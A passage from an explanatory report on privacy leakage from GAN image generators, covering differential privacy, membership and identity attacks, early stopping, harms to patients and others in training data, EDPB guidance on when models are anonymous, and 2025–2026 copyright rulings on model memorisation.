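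The noise harms training because it affects every parameter. The discriminators in Gong and colleagues' tests have 1.8 million parameters, so the noise in this example would have a length of about $0.002 \times \sqrt{1{,}800{,}000}$, or 2.7, which is longer than the average gradient can be. Every update also uses up some of the privacy allowance, so longer training requires more noise for the same $\varepsilon$.

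### How noise in the discriminator protects the generator

In an ordinary GAN, the generator learns about the training images only through the discriminator. If the discriminator is trained with differential privacy, the generator is therefore computed only from private output. Gong and colleagues explain that such post-processing cannot weaken the guarantee. A developer can train the generator against the noisy discriminator for as many steps as necessary and publish both networks, and the same $\varepsilon$ covers both.

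This argument fails if training images influence the generator in any other way. Memorisation rejection compares every generated image with the training set, so the generator's updates would depend directly on the training images. ADA sets the strength of the alterations according to the discriminator's scores for training images. Choosing the best saved version by its FID against the training set uses those images again. A developer who combined any of these methods with differential privacy would have to add noise to that step too and include it in the calculation of $\varepsilon$.

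Hayes and colleagues tested a version that adds noise inside the discriminator while it processes images. They trained a DCGAN for 500 passes over photographs of the ten most photographed people in their face collection. Their discriminator attack did no better than guessing at $\varepsilon = 1.5$, but reached 85% accuracy at $\varepsilon = 28.3$. That does not contradict the guarantee, since $e^{28.3}$ is about two trillion. Hayes and colleagues consider any $\varepsilon$ below 10 acceptable, but the images were very poor throughout that range.

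The guarantee also applies to each image rather than each person. The ten people in this test had about 160 photographs each, and $\varepsilon$ grows in proportion to the number of photographs. An $\varepsilon$ of 1.5 per photograph therefore becomes about 240 per person, which gives no meaningful protection. To protect people, a developer has to limit the combined effect of each person's photographs on each update.

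### How good are private images in 2026?

Gong and colleagues compared eight differentially private methods that use no public data. Their own method, FETA-Pro, performed best. It trains a diffusion model in stages, starting with simple summaries of the images, such as noisy averages and noisy measurements of texture. One image hardly affects an average over many images, so these summaries need relatively little noise. A small GAN-style generator turns the texture measurements into images, but it learns by matching the measurements and has no discriminator. The diffusion model trains on the real images only in the last stage, using noisy gradients.

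The table compares FETA-Pro with DP-GAN, which trains a GAN with noisy gradients. Each cell lists the FID, then a classifier's accuracy in a test of how useful the images are.

| Images | DP-GAN, $\varepsilon = 1$ | FETA-Pro, $\varepsilon = 1$ | DP-GAN, $\varepsilon = 10$ | FETA-Pro, $\varepsilon = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 57.0; 92.4% | 8.0; 97.3% | 30.3; 92.7% | 2.5; 98.6% |
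| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 74.8; 71.8% | 27.8; 83.4% | 76.9; 70.3% | 11.6; 88.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 187.5; 26.2% | 120.4; 37.9% | 138.7; 30.5% | 69.0; 47.0% |
| CelebA (faces) | 112.5; 77.9% | 48.0; 90.0% | 31.7; 89.2% | 20.0; 95.2% |
| Camelyon (medical) | 132.2; 83.2% | 31.0; 84.0% | 66.9; 79.6% | 20.3; 84.3% |

The loss of image quality from privacy protection depends heavily on the images. It is small for digits, even with $\varepsilon = 1$, but severe for CIFAR-10, where FETA-Pro reached an FID of 120.4 at $\varepsilon = 1$, compared with 2.42 for Karras and colleagues without privacy protection. Part of this difference comes from network size, because the private networks had fewer than six million parameters.

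Images with a poor FID can still be useful for training a classifier. On the medical images, which have only two categories, DP-GAN had a far worse FID than FETA-Pro at $\varepsilon = 1$, but classifier accuracy was almost the same. A hospital that wants synthetic images for this purpose should therefore measure classifier accuracy directly.

Other methods start from models trained on public images. *DP-SAPF* (2026) adapts such models to the private images. *Synthesize Privacy-Preserving High-Resolution Images via Private Textual Intermediaries* (2025) uses a language model to produce text and an existing image generator to turn that text into pictures. Public data can improve the results, but Gong and colleagues name two drawbacks. These methods do badly when no public collection resembles the private one, as may happen with unusual medical scans. Public data may also contain private information.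 For instance, the language model GPT-2 memorised a man's phone number from its public training data, and applying differential privacy later would not protect him.

### Stopping early and withholding the discriminator

The simplest way to limit leakage without changing how the networks learn is to stop training early. Yang and E's theory predicts that there is a best time to stop. Hayes and colleagues suggest running their attack throughout training and stopping when the images look good but the attack is still inaccurate. Such a point may not exist, because the attack's accuracy rose along with image quality.

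Stopping training when FID starts to worsen is not enough to prevent memorisation. Bai and colleagues point out that developers typically do this, yet researchers have still found memorisation in leading GANs. A single stopping time may also suit some images but not others. On CIFAR-10, BigGAN learned cars and ships faster than birds and frogs, and it also memorised the easier categories. Stopping early enough to avoid memorising cars could therefore leave the generated frogs poor in quality. Memorisation rejection avoids this compromise by no longer training on generated images that are already close enough to training images, while continuing to train on the rest.

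Withholding the discriminator doesn't reduce image quality and can remove a large part of the leakage risk, since attacks that use only generated images are usually much weaker. But it also makes it hard for other people to continue the training or check the discriminator for overfitting.

Withholding the discriminator protects least when the training set is very small. Chen and colleagues' results show that with only a few hundred faces, generated images alone can be enough to identify members of the training set. In that case, withholding the discriminator achieves almost nothing, and a larger training set would help much more.

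## What does leakage mean for the people in the data, and for the law?

Leakage harms people when it reveals something private about them. Sometimes this requires a copied image, but often an outsider only needs to learn that a person's image was in the training set.

### What could an outsider learn about someone?

In the retina experiment by Hayes and colleagues, every training image showed one of the more advanced stages of diabetic retinopathy. Anyone who has a person's retina scan and finds out that the GAN was trained on it learns the diagnosis, even if the GAN never copies an image. However, an eye specialist could make the diagnosis from the scan alone. Membership reveals more when the images don't show what the patients have in common. If a hospital trained a GAN on chest X-rays from patients in a trial of an HIV drug, a normal X-ray would not reveal that a patient has HIV, but its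 presence in the training set would.

Hayes and colleagues also give the example of a face generator trained on a database of criminals, where membership could expose someone's criminal history. To test for membership, an outsider would need the police photograph itself, which few people have. An identity attack needs only other photographs of the person, which are often on social media. In one of Webster and colleagues' tests, though, 18 of the 59 people flagged were not in the training set. If the training photographs had come from the police, those 18 would have wrongly appeared to have criminal records. The attack would also probably find few of the people in a large police database, because each person accounts for only a small share of the photographs.

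Outsiders can see a training image itself only if a generated image copies it. Hardly anyone could recognise a person from a copied retinal image, but a copied chest X-ray might show a tumour, and a relative or colleague might recognise the patient from an unusual implant.

A hospital that releases a synthetic medical dataset as anonymous could cause any of these harms, even if it tested the data in good faith. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, synthetic census data exposed the one person with a rare native country, although every dataset had passed a common privacy test. The harms would be hard to undo, because the hospital can't recall copies that others have downloaded, and recipients who believe the data are anonymous may pass them on.

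Hayes and colleagues present the medical and police examples as hypothetical. They add that membership inference is often a first step. Once attackers know that a model contains information about someone, they can try other attacks to learn more.

### Membership tests as evidence of misuse

Membership tests can also benefit the people in the data. Hayes and colleagues suggest that regulators could use them to support a suspicion that a developer trained on personal data without a legal basis, or for a purpose incompatible with the original one. Their example of such misuse is DeepMind's use of UK National Health Service medical records for purposes beyond direct patient care.

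Someone who suspects that a developer used their photograph already has the photograph that the test requires. But its score means little without the scores of similar photographs that the developer did not use, and usually only the developer knows which those are. Photographs taken after the model's release were certainly not used, but they may differ from the person's photograph in other ways, such as the camera used.

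Testing many photographs from one owner can give much stronger evidence that a developer trained on them than testing a single one. Suppose an attack flags 5% of training images and 1% of other images, and a photographer tests 1,000 pictures. If the developer used none of them, the attack should flag about 10, and chance would rarely change that number by more than about 6. If the developer used them all, it should flag about 50. The photographer could then be confident that the developer had used the collection, even though the attack misses 95% of training images. This assumes the 1% rate holds for the photographer's pictures, which it might not if their style is unusual.

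A near-exact copy of a detailed photograph is stronger evidence that the photograph was in the training data than any membership test score, because a generator is very unlikely to produce such a copy by chance. Failing to find a copy, or getting a low score, does not show that the developer left the photograph out. Even without proof from a membership test, a reasonable suspicion can give a regulator reason to investigate and examine the developer's training records.

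### When is a trained model personal data?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data, which is any information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. It does not apply to anonymous information. Training on photographs of identifiable people therefore falls under the GDPR, but it is less obvious whether the finished model does.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together Europe's data protection regulators. In 2024, the Irish regulator asked it whether a model trained on personal data always counts as anonymous. The EDPB answered no in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), so regulators have to decide case by case. The opinion is guidance for regulators, not legislation.

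Some models can't be anonymous because their purpose is to provide personal data about people in the training set. The EDPB's example is a model trained to mimic a particular person's voice. By the same reasoning, a GAN designed to generate new pictures of a named person would not be anonymous.

Other models may still have "absorbed" personal data in their parameters. The EDPB considers such a model anonymous only if two things are very unlikely for every person in the training data:

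1. Someone extracts personal data about that person directly from the model.
2. Someone obtains such data from the model's output, whether deliberately or by accident.

The EDPB says the likelihood must be "insignificant", so it need not be zero. Regulators must consider all the means the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time and the available technology. A published model may therefore need to withstand more attacks than one that only employees can use.

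For a GAN, the first condition corresponds roughly to white-box attacks and the second to black-box attacks. The discriminator is trained on personal data too, so it could count as personal data even if the generator is anonymous. Keeping the discriminator private may not be enough, because the EDPB tells regulators to also consider unintended disclosure.

Whether a model is anonymous also matters if the developer broke the law during training. If the developer can show that the model is anonymous, the EDPB considers that the GDPR does not apply to its operation and that the earlier breach should not make later use unlawful. If the model still contains personal data, another company should check whether it was trained unlawfully before using it.

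### The 2026 draft guidelines

In July 2026, the EDPB adopted a draft of more general guidance, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). The EDPB accepted comments until 30 October 2026, so the final version may differ.

The draft takes account of EDPS v SRB, a 2025 judgment by the EU's Court of Justice, and explains that the same information can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another. Suppose a hospital gives synthetic X-rays to an independent research institute that has no realistic way to identify the patients. The X-rays could be anonymous for the institute, even if the hospital could still identify someone. But if the institute is likely to pass them on to somebody who can identify patients, they are personal data for the institute too. A hospital that publishes the X-rays has to consider everyone who might download them.

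The draft sets three criteria for anonymity. The data must not contain a unique combination of details about one person, nobody should be able to link the data to other information about the same person, and nobody should be able to infer anything "specific and meaningful" about an individual from the data. Data that meet all three criteria are anonymous, and data that fail any of them need further analysis. The EDPB lists membership inference under the third criterion. In its example, someone can use a dataset made from a rowing club's records to work out that a man called Alex is a member.

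An inference about a person does not count as leakage if it comes from general knowledge. For example, a doctor might learn from synthetic X-rays that a certain shadow is a sign of disease, and then diagnose a new patient. The diagnosis reveals something about the patient, but it does not depend on the patient's own X-ray having been in the training set.

The EDPB suggests separating the two cases by producing the data twice, once from all the records and once without those of the person concerned. If the inference works only when the person's records are included, the data relate to that person. Researchers make the same comparison when they train shadow models, and differential privacy limits how much the two results can differ. By this standard, Yao and colleagues' synthetic census data related to the person they exposed, because the rare native country appeared only when the GAN had trained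 on that person's record.

For face photographs, this comparison requires removing every picture of the person, so a differential privacy guarantee that covers only single images would not be enough.

Developers do not avoid these requirements by using synthetic data. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), also a draft, recommend that developers consider synthetic data instead of personal data. But the anonymisation guidelines name both synthetic data and AI models as sources from which people may infer information about individuals. A hospital also needs a legal basis to train a GAN on patients' X-rays, even if the resulting images are anonymous.

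### What would a developer have to show?

Opinion 28/2024 asks regulators to examine how the developer chose its sources, removed unnecessary personal data, trained the model and limited what its output can reveal. For training, the EDPB mentions methods that reduce overfitting and, "crucially", privacy techniques such as differential privacy. The developer should document who tested the model, how, and what they found. The tests could include membership inference and attempts to make the model reproduce training data. If the regulator can't confirm that the measures were effective, it may conclude that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

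Several of the methods for studying GANs could contribute to this evidence, but most of them leave important gaps.

| Evidence | What it could show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminator's scores for training and held-out images | Whether the discriminator overfitted | Whether the generator reveals anything |
| Nearest-neighbour and data-copying tests | Whether the generator often copies | Rare copies, and membership leakage without copies |
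| Membership and identity attacks | Whether those attacks succeed | Whether other attacks would succeed |
| Differential privacy | A limit that holds for every record and every attack | Whether the limit is strict enough |

The EDPB notes that a successful test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks the developer tried.

The requirement to protect every person is the hardest to meet with tests. Suppose a GAN is trained on scans from 100,000 patients, and an attack could identify 300 of them. If the developer tried the attack on 1,000 randomly chosen patients, there would be a 5% chance of missing all 300. The developer has all the records and could test everyone, but the strongest attacks require training many additional models.

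An attack also has to be reliable to count as a breach of anonymity. In its draft guidelines, the EDPB describes an attack that correctly infers one employee's salary, but the attacker can't tell which of the results is correct. The EDPB does not regard this as a breach, but an attack that identifies even one person with high confidence can be one. Developers should therefore report an attack's results at a very low false-positive rate, as well as its average accuracy.

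Developers can't easily dismiss an attack as too expensive. The EDPB notes that anyone can rent computing power fairly cheaply, and expects AI agents to make attacks cheaper still. It also warns against relying on attackers' lack of motivation, and does not treat a contractual ban as equivalent to a legal one. Licence terms that forbid attacks on a published generator would therefore not make it anonymous.

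Differential privacy comes closest to what the law requires, but a developer would still have to choose an $\varepsilon$ small enough to make identification unlikely, and the opinion gives no such value. The developer would also have to apply the privacy guarantee to all of a person's images together and show that the training program worked as intended.

### Do a model's parameters contain copies?

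In November 2025, two courts reached different conclusions about whether a trained model can itself be a copy of the works it was trained on, though neither case concerned a GAN. In London, the High Court rejected Getty Images' remaining copyright claim over Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model. The court accepted that an "article" in copyright law can be intangible, as Wilkins (2025) explains in *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*. But it ruled that a model that "does not store or reproduce any copyright works" is not an infringing copy, according to Engadget's *UK High Court sides with Stability AI over Getty in copyright case*. Carlini and colleagues had already extracted training images from a version of Stable Diffusion. Getty received permission to appeal in December 2025 (Tobitt, 2025), and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright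 questions* later reported that the case was about to go before the Court of Appeal. In Munich, a regional court ruled for GEMA, a German music rights society, in a case about song lyrics in OpenAI's language models. The court treated memorisation inside the model as reproduction in its own right, Meese (2025) reports in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*, even though the model stores the lyrics as probability values, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. OpenAI announced an appeal, according to Härting, another law firm. In 2026 the same court ruled against the music generator Suno and compared its model to a compressed JPEG or MP3 file, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026). If a court applied the Munich reasoning to a GAN, the main question would be whether a training image can be recovered from it, so membership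 leakage alone would probably not be enough.
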